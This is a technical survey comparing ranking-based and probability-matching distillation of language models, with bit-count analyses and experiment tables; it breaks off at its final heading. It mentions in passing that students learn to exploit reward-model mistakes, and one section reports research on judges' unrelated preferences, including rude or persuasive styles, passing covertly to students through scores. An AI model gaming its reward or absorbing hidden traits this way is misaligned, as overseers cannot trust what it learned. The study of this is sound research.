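If the student writes eight 500-token answers to one prompt and the teacher ranks them, the ranking carries at most 15.3 bits for 4,000 tokens of output, or 1.9 bits per answer. If the teacher instead ranks the student's top ten tokens at each position, as in TSD-KD, the rankings for the first 30 tokens of a single answer can carry about 650 bits. Writing more answers per prompt hardly narrows the gap, since a ranking of sixteen answers carries at most 44.3 bits, or 2.8 per answer.

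A teacher that also chooses the list can convey much more. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, naming one token conveys up to 17.2 bits, so naming eight in order conveys up to 138. Only 15.3 of those bits come from the order, and the other 122 come from which eight tokens are on the list. By this measure, who chooses the list matters far more than the order, and O3PD can give the student much more information at each position than TSD-KD's ranking term can.

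However, the 122-bit figure applies only if the student's own predictions give no clue to which tokens the teacher will list. If all eight were certain to be among the student's top 100, identifying them would take 37 bits. If they were certain to be among its top 16, it would take 14 bits, slightly less than specifying their order. The teacher's choice of tokens therefore provides the most information when the two models favour very different tokens.

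The table gives the limits for several kinds of signal, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and answers of 500 tokens.

| Signal from the teacher | Limit in bits | Limit for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong verdict | 1 per answer | 1 |
| Ranking of eight answers | 15.3 per prompt | 1.9 |
| Order of the student's top ten tokens, in a 30-token opener | 21.8 per position | 650 |
| One token | 17.2 per position | 8,600 |
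| Names and order of the teacher's top eight tokens | 138 per position | 69,000 |
| All probabilities, stored at 16 bits each | 2.4 million per position | 1.2 billion |

The last row reflects only the size of the file, because a probability can have any number of decimal places.

A token drawn at random from the teacher's distribution usually carries far less than 17.2 bits. On average it carries the teacher's entropy, which is 0.76 bits for the teacher that gives Canberra 84% and 1.56 bits for the undecided teacher, which splits 40%, 35% and 25%. Unlike repeated likelihood rankings, though, repeated samples keep adding information. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that training on sampled text has the same objective as training on the teacher's full distribution, because the samples reproduce that distribution on average. After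 1,000 samples, a student would have seen "Canberra" about 840 times and could estimate its probability closely, whereas 1,000 likelihood rankings would all show it the same order.

### A fixed number of bits per attempt

Thinking Machines also uses bits to explain why distillation can be faster than outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the student learns only whether its final answer was right. The company argues that such training teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, regardless of length, while the amount distillation teaches grows with the number of tokens. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most 1 bit, and less when the result is predictable. The average is 0.47 bits if the student solves a problem 10% of the time, and 0.08 bits if it solves it 1% of the time. By this reasoning, answer-level ranking resembles reinforcement learning, and token-level ranking resembles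 distillation.

To compare reinforcement learning with distillation, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final level of performance, and distillation took fewer than ten. The difference in compute was even larger. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less, partly because it worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

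This comparison does not cleanly measure bits, because the first run had to discover a good strategy by trial and error, while the second only had to copy it. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute on this search. The student also shared its teacher's architecture and starting weights, so it could in principle match the teacher exactly. The teacher provided its log-probability for each token the student wrote, so the experiment shows that a model can learn much faster from feedback on every token than from one verdict per answer, but it did not test rankings.

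### What the student could not predict

The upper limits describe what a ranking could tell a student that knew nothing. A student that already expects the teacher's order learns little from seeing it. The Plackett-Luce loss measures exactly how unexpected the order was. If $P(\pi)$ is the probability the student's scores give to the teacher's order and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for that ranking, then the surprise in bits is

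$$-\log_2 P(\pi) = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\ln 2}$$

A student that scores all $k$ candidates equally gives every order a probability of $1/k!$, so its surprise equals the upper limit. In the equation example, the teacher ranked "subtract" first, then "add", then "divide", and the student gave this order a probability of 31%. Its surprise was 1.71 bits, and the limit for three items is 2.58 bits. After training raised the logit of "subtract" from 2 to 3.5, the same ranking would carry only 0.69 bits.

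A single surprise can exceed the limit. If the student's logit for the worse of two tokens is 5 higher than for the better one, learning the right order is a surprise of 7.2 bits, while the limit for comparing two items is 1 bit. The limit applies to the average surprise of a student whose expectations are correct. A student that is confidently wrong has extra surprise, which is another way to explain why a ranking loss pushes hardest on reversed pairs.

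Training can't always remove a student's surprise at a ranking. The order in a likelihood ranking is fixed, so a student with enough capacity could learn to predict it and bring its surprise close to zero, but a judge's verdicts may vary. If a judge prefers answer A to answer B 70% of the time, even a student that knows this figure will average 0.88 bits of surprise per comparison, and it can learn nothing more from further comparisons of the two. A high loss can therefore mean that the student has much left to learn, or only that the judge is inconsistent.

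Surprise also varies from token to token within an answer. In an example from Thinking Machines, a 4-billion-parameter student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. A much larger teacher that could solve the problem gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. A 500-token answer may have only a few positions where the teacher provides new information, so multiplying the limit for one position by 500 greatly overstates the total.

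Much of each list's capacity goes to ordering tokens that hardly matter. Choosing the first of eight tokens accounts for 3 of the 15.3 bits, the second for 2.8 and the third for 2.6. The remaining 6.9 bits, or 45%, go to the order of the last five. A confident teacher would almost never write any of those five, so a student could assign their order a very low probability without being any worse at the task.

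The upper limit can be a poor predictor of accuracy. Han and colleagues used O3PD to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on lists of 4, 8 and 16 tokens from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Naming and ordering the tokens takes up to 69, 138 and 275 bits per position, respectively. The student's average accuracy on three maths competitions was 40.0%, 40.7% and 39.7%. Differences this small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that quadrupling the upper limit helped.

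Large surprises can also fall on the wrong tokens. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a blog post by nrehiew, describes a method in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is given the solution. The two copies' predictions differed more on style words, such as "wait" and "alright", than on mathematical terms such as "exponent". Much of what a student learned from such a signal would therefore be style. In nrehiew's view, a separate signal for every token avoids the sparseness of a single outcome per answer but makes each update noisier and more biased.

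### Comparisons that are sometimes wrong

Errors in a ranking shrink its content quickly. Suppose that either of two answers is equally likely to be the better one, that a comparison is right with probability $p$, and that nothing marks the mistakes. The comparison then carries

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about the true order. This is 1 bit at 100% accuracy, 0.53 at 90%, 0.12 at 70% and nothing at 50%. A judge that is right 70% of the time sounds more than half as good as a perfect one, but it takes at least nine of its comparisons to supply the information in one perfect comparison.

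Repeating a comparison helps only if the errors are independent. If each comparison is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of nine independent comparisons is right about 90% of the time. But an error caused by a judge's bias toward longer answers will usually recur in all nine.

Reward models can be even less accurate on the student's own answers, which are the ones that matter in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and used a stronger reward model's scores as the ground truth. On pairs of answers written by the student, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the five were right 59% to 66% of the time, which corresponds to 0.02 to 0.08 bits per comparison.

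The reward model that was most accurate on pairs from an existing dataset, at 76%, was least accurate on pairs of the student's own answers, at 59%. Each of its comparisons carried 0.21 bits of information on the dataset pairs and 0.02 bits on the student's pairs. A benchmark built from other models' answers can therefore overstate a judge's usefulness to a particular student about tenfold.

The formula ignores direction, so it assigns the same amount of information to a judge that is right 35% of the time as to one that is right 65% of the time. This matters for likelihood rankings because, in Hong and colleagues' test on competition problems, the teacher's average log-probability favoured the correct answer in only 35% of pairs. Someone who knew this could reverse the rankings and be right more often than not, but a student trained on the original rankings would learn to prefer wrong answers.

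The formula also treats all comparisons as equally reliable. Suppose half of a teacher's comparisons are right 90% of the time and the other half are coin flips. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but if each comparison were labeled with the half it came from, the student would get 0.27 bits per comparison on average instead of 0.12. The gap between the teacher's scores can indicate reliability, since close calls are usually the least reliable, but a bare ranking omits the gap.

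### Estimating scores from many comparisons

A large number of noisy comparisons can still reveal the scores behind them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how quickly. They assume that every answer has $d$ known features and that its reward is a weighted sum of them, which is like training only the last layer of a reward model. Judges choose between answers at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the estimate is the set of weights that makes their choices most probable. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the weights is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

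$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons, and a reward with twice as many features needs about twice as many for the same accuracy.

The constant gets much worse when rewards can differ widely. If one answer wins almost every time, we can tell that it is better but not by how much. The theorem does not cover likelihood rankings, because their order never varies.

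The theorem's error measure gives weight to the features on which the compared answers differed, so it guarantees little about features on which they were alike. Zhu and colleagues note that learning could be faster if new pairs were chosen to differ in ways that earlier comparisons covered poorly. Two near-identical answers from the same student are a poor choice by this standard, even if the judge ranks them correctly.

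There are two ways to estimate the reward from rankings of $K$ answers. One uses the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. The other splits the ranking into all its pairs and treats them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates approach the true reward, and that the Plackett-Luce estimate has a smaller error once there is enough data.

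The pairwise comparisons in a ranking overlap, since some of their results follow from others. The 28 comparisons in a ranking of eight answers would carry up to 28 bits if they were independent, but the ranking carries at most 15.3 bits.

The theory is less helpful on how long the lists should be. For a limited amount of data, the proven bound for the whole-ranking method is worse than the bound for pairs by a factor that grows with the square of the list length $K$. Zhu and colleagues think this comes from a loose proof, not a real disadvantage. Neither bound shrinks as the lists get longer, so we can't tell from them how much a student gains when the teacher ranks eight answers instead of four.

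A good estimate of the reward can still lead to a bad choice of answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however large the number of comparisons $n$. This happens because an answer that the judges rarely compared may look best by chance. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Zhu and colleagues see this as a justification for the usual penalty on moving away from the reference model, which keeps the student near answers that the comparisons cover.

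### When the scores barely vary

A teacher that ranks every answer correctly can still train the student slowly if its scores are close together. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the strength of the training signal for each answer depends on how far its score is from the average. Suppose one teacher scores four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and another scores them 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68. Both rank the answers in the same order, but the second teacher's signal is a tenth as strong unless the algorithm rescales the scores.

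Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the starting student's answers to each prompt get similar scores. The time it takes to raise the average reward by a set amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores across the starting student's answers, averaged over prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. For a simplified student with one adjustable number per answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest.

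To test this, they compressed the scores they treated as the truth, which kept the order but reduced the variance from 0.26 to 0.11. The five trained reward models, which made many mistakes, had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The Pythia student improved much more slowly with the compressed scores than with the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true scores themselves.

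After one pass, the variance of a reward model's scores correlated at 0.83 with the student's true improvement. Accuracy on the student's own answers correlated at −0.28, and a measure combining the two correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, the five trained ones and the one with compressed scores, so they illustrate the theorem but don't establish how much variance matters in general.

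Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall, because the student learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A second experiment compared four public reward models. Training with the one whose scores varied most produced the largest rise in that model's own scores, but not in the true reward, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from student to student. A reward model may clearly separate one student's answers but give nearly the same score to all of another's.

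The problem applies only to methods that use the scores directly. Razin and colleagues give best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as an example of a method that doesn't. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. If each place in a ranking earns a fixed number of points, the scores always have the same spread, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect. But fixed points cannot create differences between the answers themselves. If a student writes almost the same answer eight times, the teacher's ranking will mostly reflect trivial details, and training will give those details full weight.

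### Preferences that travel with the scores

Some of those details may reflect preferences of the judge that have nothing to do with the task. Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. Earlier work found this in students trained on text a teacher wrote. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether it also happens when a student trains only on its own text and a judge's scores.

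The students were a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. Each wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. A judge that favoured one animal scored each list by its likelihood, and the student trained on these scores for 80 steps with GRPO, in groups of eight. The rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. In the main experiment, the judge was a version of the student's own starting model.

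Training can shift a student's preferences for many reasons, so Kim and Choi ran the experiment in pairs. Both runs in a pair started from the same weights and prompts, but the two judges favoured different animals. They then measured the probability each student assigned to the two animals' names in statements about its favourite animal, and compared how it had changed in the two runs.

Kim and Choi planned 48 settings, which combined two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They dropped two settings because too few of the lists followed the rules. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference shifted towards the judge's animal, by a standard under which about 5% of such findings should be false. Six of the 17 used only numbers. The effects were small, with the ratio of the two names' probabilities typically differing by a few per cent between the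 two runs, and by 18% at most. In the 12 settings where they also sampled answers, no change in the student's choices was statistically reliable after they corrected for the number of tests.

The order of the scores appeared to be enough to pass on the preference. In two settings, Kim and Choi replaced each group's eight scores with evenly spaced values in the same order, and the effect did not detectably change. With eight pairs of runs per setting, this test could have missed a moderate difference. When they removed only the part of the scores on which the two judges disagreed, the effect disappeared in both settings. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that better-or-worse labels on a student's own text can pass on a judge's unrelated preference.

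The bit counts make this less surprising. Each of Kim and Choi's runs used about 2,560 rankings, each of eight lists, which together could carry up to 39,000 bits. Conveying a slight preference for one animal over another takes very few of those bits, even if the judge's favourite has only a small influence on each ranking.

The effect depended on how well the judge matched the student. When the judge came from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no reliable shift in any setting. They also found none in 16 tests with judges of 8 billion parameters, half of which were from the student's own family. These judges' scores reflected their favourite animals, but the judges favoured different lists from the ones that would have shifted the student. Since a teacher in distillation is usually larger than its student, the risk in distillation may be lower than in the main experiment. However,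 16 tests cannot rule out an effect this small.

Kim and Choi also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, the students' descriptions of their own manner had shifted reliably in six of 12 settings, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The choices implied by the students' probabilities moved by about one percentage point at most.

The students were small, the training runs were short, and lists of syllables or numbers are unlike ordinary answers. When answers differ in quality, quality may determine most of the ranking, and a judge's incidental preferences may affect it less. Kim and Choi recommend having the judge score samples from the student before training, to measure whether the scores reflect an unwanted preference and whether they would push the student towards it. In their 12 settings with rude, harsh and persuasive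 judges, these measurements identified the three in which the student's preferences did not shift at any point.

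## Do students trained on rankings do better than students trained to match?

In the O3PD experiment, which is the most direct comparison, students that learned only the teacher's order scored slightly higher on mathematics competitions than students that matched its probabilities. Both kinds of student saw the same eight teacher tokens at each position. The tests of TSD-KD and of methods for whole answers change several things at once, so it is harder to tell how much of those methods' gains comes from ranking.

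### The O3PD experiments

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3 students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They paired each student with every larger teacher of 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, which made six pairs. Students trained to match minimised the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the teacher over the teacher's eight most probable tokens, at a temperature of 1. Students trained on rankings used the adjacent loss on the same eight tokens. Both methods used the same learning rate and batch size, and ran for 100 training steps.

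The tests were three competitions with 30 problems each: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament). Each student answered every problem 12 times. The table gives average accuracy over the three competitions.

| Student | Teacher | Before training (%) | Matching (%) | Ranking (%) | Ranking's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14B | 62.2 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 0.6 |
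| 4B | 14B | 61.5 | 60.9 | 63.2 | 2.3 |
| 4B | 8B | 61.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 1.9 |
| 1.7B | 14B | 37.7 | 39.1 | 39.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.7B | 8B | 37.7 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 2.6 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 37.7 | 38.0 | 40.9 | 2.9 |

Students trained on rankings had the higher average score in all six pairs. On individual competitions, they scored higher in 14 of 18 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in three. Most of their lead came from AIME 2025, where it averaged 3.4 points, compared with 1.6 on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on HMMT.

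Each average is taken over 1,080 answers. If every problem were equally hard, a score of 40% would have a standard error of 1.5 points from the sampling of answers, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of 2.1 points. Problems vary in difficulty, so the true standard errors are somewhat smaller, but a lead of 2 or 3 points in one pair is still weak evidence. Six leads out of six are harder to attribute to luck. If the pairs were independent and either student were equally likely to lead, this would happen only once in 64 tries. However, the results are not independent, because the pairs share students, teachers and problems, and Han and colleagues trained with only one random seed.

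In these experiments, matching improved the students by only half a point on average and made both 4-billion-parameter students slightly worse. Ranking improved every student, by 1.7 to 3.2 points. Because matching barely worked in this setting, the experiments don't show how ranking would compare where matching works well.

When a 1.7-billion-parameter student was trained to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher, its accuracy peaked at 38.1% after 20 steps and then fell below the untrained student's 37.7%. With ranking, accuracy was highest at the last step, at 40.7%. Han and colleagues tested the students every 20 steps and reported the best checkpoint for each method. Choosing checkpoints by their test results inflates both scores a little, but here it favoured matching, which peaked early. The ranking run ended too soon to show whether the student would eventually get worse as the loss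 kept widening the gaps between tokens.

Han and colleagues also used this pair to compare ranking losses. The adjacent loss reached 40.7%, ListMLE 40.6%, the loss over all pairs 40.2% and the top-weighted loss 39.4%. With the adjacent loss, lists of four and 16 tokens did almost as well as lists of eight. All six ranking runs beat matching, so the result does not depend on one loss or list length. But all six were compared with the same matching run, so if that run happened to score low, every comparison would overstate the advantage of ranking.

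### What the students learned

The matching student stayed closer to the teacher's probabilities, as its loss required. The ranking student ordered tokens more like the teacher did, with a clearly higher Kendall's $\tau$, and its top eight tokens overlapped more with the teacher's. The two students agreed with the teacher's first choice about equally often. Copying the probabilities more closely did not lead to better answers, at least in this pair.

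The ranking student also had higher entropy throughout training, which could distort a comparison of accuracy. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that the choice of divergence raises or lowers a student's entropy. At a sampling temperature of 1, a student with more entropy is more likely to pick a wrong token somewhere in a long solution, so a loss that raises entropy can look worse than another even if its student has learned just as much. Han and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, and the ranking student still scored better, so this effect would have hidden part of its lead.

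The 1.7-billion-parameter student moved several times further from its starting point with ranking than with matching. Han and colleagues suggest that ranking leaves a small student freer to change. The same learning rate may also have produced larger changes with the ranking loss, in which case a higher rate might have helped matching. This effect is unlikely to explain all of ranking's advantage, because the 4-billion-parameter students moved about equally far with both methods and ranking still led by about 2 points.

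### How strong was the matching baseline?

Han and colleagues trained students to match the teacher at six teacher temperatures from 0.25 to 8. The best temperature ranged from 0.25 to 2, depending on the teacher-student pair. For students with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the choice of temperature changed accuracy on HMMT by up to 6.4 points. With the 14-billion-parameter teacher, a 0.6-billion-parameter student reached 11.9% accuracy at a temperature of 1 but only 1.1% at 8.

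Each of these runs lasted only three training steps, and the test had only 30 problems, so chance may explain much of the variation in the best temperature. The collapse at high temperatures is clearer. A ranking loss has the practical advantage of not needing a tuned temperature. But the main experiments used a temperature of 1 for every pair, even where another value had looked better, so they compare ranking with untuned matching.

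The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Han and colleagues used, may also have been a poor choice. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), a DeepSeek student with 1.5 billion parameters did best on AIME 2024 with the reverse KL. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was less stable and less accurate, and training with the forward KL collapsed. In *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), which tested the much older GPT-2 models, the reverse KL did better at a temperature of 1, but the forward KL did better at a suitable higher temperature, including when the student trained on its own text. The best divergence thus seems to depend on the temperature and the models, so a strong baseline would tune the divergence and temperature together.

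Tuning one setting of a matching method can make about as much difference as switching to ranking. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's score on AIME 2024 ranged from 8.8% to 10.8% depending on the weight of a forward KL term. That 2-point range is close to ranking's average lead of 1.8 points in the O3PD experiments. Temperature also matters, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that the reverse KL was more sensitive than the forward KL to the temperature used to generate the training text.

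The choice of teachers may explain why matching did so little. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that a higher-scoring teacher is not always useful. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student gained little from the ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which came from the same training pipeline. It gained much more from a version of that teacher with additional reinforcement learning on mathematics. In a similar test with DeepSeek models, a student closed more than 80% of the gap to a teacher with additional training, but gained nothing from a slightly stronger teacher without that training.

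Han and colleagues used only ordinary Qwen3 models as teachers. Ranking may be a better way to learn from such teachers, or its advantage may disappear with teachers that also work well for matching.

### Gains that don't need a teacher

Some of the improvement may not come from the teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest student in the O3PD experiments, without a teacher. One version gave selected tokens in the student's own text a fixed negative reward of −0.5, which made the student less likely to write them again. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. A fixed positive reward of 0.2 had the opposite effect, and the student's answers shrank to almost nothing within 40 steps.

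This matters for ranking because the loss keeps widening gaps between outputs that the student already ranks in the right order, which reinforces the student's own preferences. Training a student on its own ranking, or on a shuffled version of the teacher's, could measure this effect. Neither the O3PD nor the TSD-KD experiments include such a control, so it is unclear how much the teacher contributes.

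### What ranking adds to TSD-KD

Kim and Baek tested TSD-KD mainly with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. It came first among the distillation methods they compared on nine of ten benchmarks and was 0.1 points behind on the tenth, a programming test. Its largest lead was on MATH, a set of competition problems. The TSD-KD student scored 26.1%, compared with 18.1% for generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), the on-policy matching method of Agarwal and colleagues. Across their experiments with different models, a student scored higher than its teacher on four of the ten benchmarks.

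Only the runs in which Kim and Baek added the parts of the method separately show the effect of the ranking term alone. GSM-Plus is a harder version of the school math problems in GSM8K, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-STEM covers science and mathematics.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Plus (%) | MATH (%) | IFEval (%) | MMLU-STEM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching (GKD) | 57.9 | 39.9 | 18.1 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
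| Weighted matching | 58.3 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 48.1 |
| Weighted matching and ranking | 58.6 | 40.4 | 20.9 | 54.9 | 49.4 |
| Weighted matching and entropy term | 59.0 | 39.8 | 22.3 | 54.1 | 49.3 |
| All three | 60.1 | 40.5 | 26.1 | 55.2 | 50.0 |

Adding ranking to weighted matching raised the MATH score from 18.2% to 20.9%, but GSM8K only from 58.3% to 58.6%. When training already included the entropy term, ranking raised MATH from 22.3% to 26.1% and GSM8K from 59.0% to 60.1%. Averaged over the five benchmarks, ranking added 1.0 points without the entropy term and 1.5 with it. The entropy term, which trains the student to be more decisive and doesn't use the teacher, added 1.1 points to weighted matching, about as much as ranking did.

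No reported run uses ranking alone. The results suggest that ranking can add something to matching, but not that it can replace it.

The MATH scores also need caution. The teacher scored only 21.7% on MATH, but 80.3% on GSM8K and 77.6% on MMLU-Pro-Math, a demanding multiple-choice test. Such a large gap suggests the MATH score may partly reflect how a model presents its answer. If so, a student could raise its score by learning the expected format, without getting better at mathematics.

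TSD-KD lost its advantage on MATH when Kim and Baek used LoRA, which changes only a small share of the weights. It scored 18.4%, while GKD scored 18.9%. TSD-KD still had the best average over six benchmarks, at 43.5% against 42.6% for the runner-up. With full training on other models, its lead over GKD on MATH was 1.7 points for a Gemma2 pair and 5.2 for a Qwen3 pair. These runs used the whole TSD-KD method, so they don't show how much ranking contributed. LoRA does not seem to prevent ranking from helping in general, since Han and colleagues used LoRA for all their students.

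### List length and the opener

Kim and Baek got their best results with lists of ten tokens, which averaged 45.7% over six benchmarks. Lists of twenty averaged 44.5%, and lists of five also did worse than lists of ten. Kim and Baek suggest that a long list adds noise. In the O3PD experiments, by contrast, list length made little difference.

The longer list in TSD-KD may have done worse because ranking counted for too much, rather than because the extra tokens were noisy. TSD-KD sums its ranking loss over the list, so a student that scores all candidates equally has a ranking loss of 15.1 per position with ten candidates and 42.3 with twenty. If the weight $\alpha$ stays at 0.1, doubling the list nearly triples the ranking term relative to the other two terms. O3PD largely avoids this problem by averaging over the comparisons in a list.

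The test of the opener has the same weakness. Students performed best when ranking stopped at 10% of the answer's total entropy, and worse when it covered the whole answer. Kim and Baek conclude that the teacher should intervene only at the start. But the loss is also a sum over positions, so extending the opener increases the weight of ranking in the loss as well as the number of tokens ranked. O3PD averages over positions, and its students improved even though the teacher ranked tokens throughout their training answers.

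Independent evidence suggests that the teacher is less useful late in a long answer. Teachers get worse at finishing a solution as the student's part of it grows. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more after 16,000. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) also describes a loss of teachability late in a response, even though the teacher's predictions there still differ from the student's.

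These results concern answers far longer than the 1,024 tokens that TSD-KD and O3PD allow in training. They support stopping at some point in the answer, but they don't support stopping after the first 10% of the entropy. They also point to a gap in the O3PD experiments, where students wrote up to 38,912 tokens when tested but neither ranking nor matching had trained them on the later parts of such long solutions.

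### Ranking whole answers or imitating the teacher

For whole answers, the obvious alternative to ranking is imitation, in which the student trains on answers written by the teacher. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found that imitation was at least as good as ranking. A common recipe at the time was to train a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then apply DPO with GPT-4's preferences. The second stage could raise a model's win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 percentage points, but it also replaced GPT-3.5 with a stronger teacher.

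Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the same models directly on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. These models matched or beat those trained on GPT-4's preferences, and results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage of training, its preferences added little or nothing. The model that supplied the preferences also judged the final test, which should have favoured training on preferences.

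Each pair in the experiment contained one answer from the first-stage teacher and one from the student, because this worked better than using two student answers. The experiment was therefore not a pure test of ranking a student's own answers. The standard recipe that *daDPO* (2025) describes is even further from ranking, since it always treats the teacher's answer as the better one, as PLaD does. Imitation also differs from matching probabilities, because the student trains only on the words the teacher wrote.

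Sharma and colleagues explain their result with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers are typically around the 80th percentile in quality and the student's around the 40th. A student that imitates the teacher reaches roughly the teacher's level. A student trained on preferences learns to choose the best of the answers it already writes, and almost none of those are as good as the teacher's. Training on preferences could work better than imitation if the student sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile.

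Later studies often started with more capable students, and several found that training on the student's own answers worked better. Preference-Aligned Distillation beat probability matching on all three of its main benchmarks, and CoTD-PO did much worse when Niu and colleagues replaced the student's answers with the teacher's. These results are compatible with the simulation, because a student that already follows instructions well is more likely to produce good answers for the teacher to choose from.

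### Keeping the teacher's advantages and values

Two methods from 2025 give the student more than a choice of winner. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, compare two versions of the teacher, one from before preference training and one from after it. The advantage of token $a$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(a) = \beta\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(a)}{p_{\text{before}}(a)}$$

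If preference training raised a token's probability from 10% to 20%, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69. If it raised the probability from 60% to 66%, the logarithm is only 0.10, although the second token is much more likely. The advantage measures how strongly preference training favoured a token, not how likely the token is. In ADPA, the student writes answers and learns to give more probability to tokens with a high advantage. It also trains on reference answers with an ordinary loss, which preserves its basic abilities.

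ADPA+ first trains the student to match the preference-trained teacher's probabilities on good and bad answers, then applies ADPA. It did better than ADPA alone on most tests, which suggests that matching and preference signals can complement each other.

Gao and colleagues also used the teacher's advantages as rewards for PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO student won 27.7% of comparisons with an ADPA student when it received one reward for the whole answer, and 40.0% when it received a reward for each token. More detailed feedback seems to help, but ADPA also uses a different training algorithm, so comparing PPO with ADPA does not isolate the effect of detail.

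Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, add information to DPO in another way. Their method, TVKD, estimates the value of a partial answer from the logits of a preference-trained teacher:

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{z_a}{\beta}\right)$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $z_a$ is the teacher's logit for token $a$. The value is high when the teacher sees many promising ways to continue. TVKD adds the change in value from each token to the next to DPO's reward. Over a whole answer, the values in the middle cancel, so only the start and the end count. In theory, this tells the student something about how much better one answer is without changing which behaviour is best.

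Both papers tested a Llama student with about 1 billion parameters and a teacher with 8 billion. They used two sets of existing preference pairs, DPO-MIX and HelpSteer2. The table shows results on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers out of 10. The two papers used different judges, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Gao and colleagues, DPO-MIX | Gao and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Kwon and colleagues, DPO-MIX | Kwon and colleagues, HelpSteer2 |
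|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | 3.40 | 3.58 | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| DPO | 3.40 | 3.38 | 3.70 | 3.77 |
| ADPA | 3.88 | 3.62 | 3.73 | 3.57 |
| ADPA+ | 4.02 | 3.99 | Not tested | Not tested |
| TVKD | Not tested | Not tested | 3.97 | 3.98 |

When Kwon and colleagues reran both methods, ADPA's lead over DPO shrank from 0.48 to 0.03 on DPO-MIX, and its lead of 0.24 on HelpSteer2 became a deficit of 0.20. They used a different judge and test procedure, and they did not test ADPA+. Still, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about a new method's lead before anyone else has reproduced it, and that applies equally to TVKD, O3PD and TSD-KD.

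DPO and TVKD used fixed pairs of answers in these tests, and the winners came from the datasets. The results are therefore better evidence about whether extra information from a teacher can improve preference training than about the effect of having a teacher rank the student's own answers.

### What would reconcile the results

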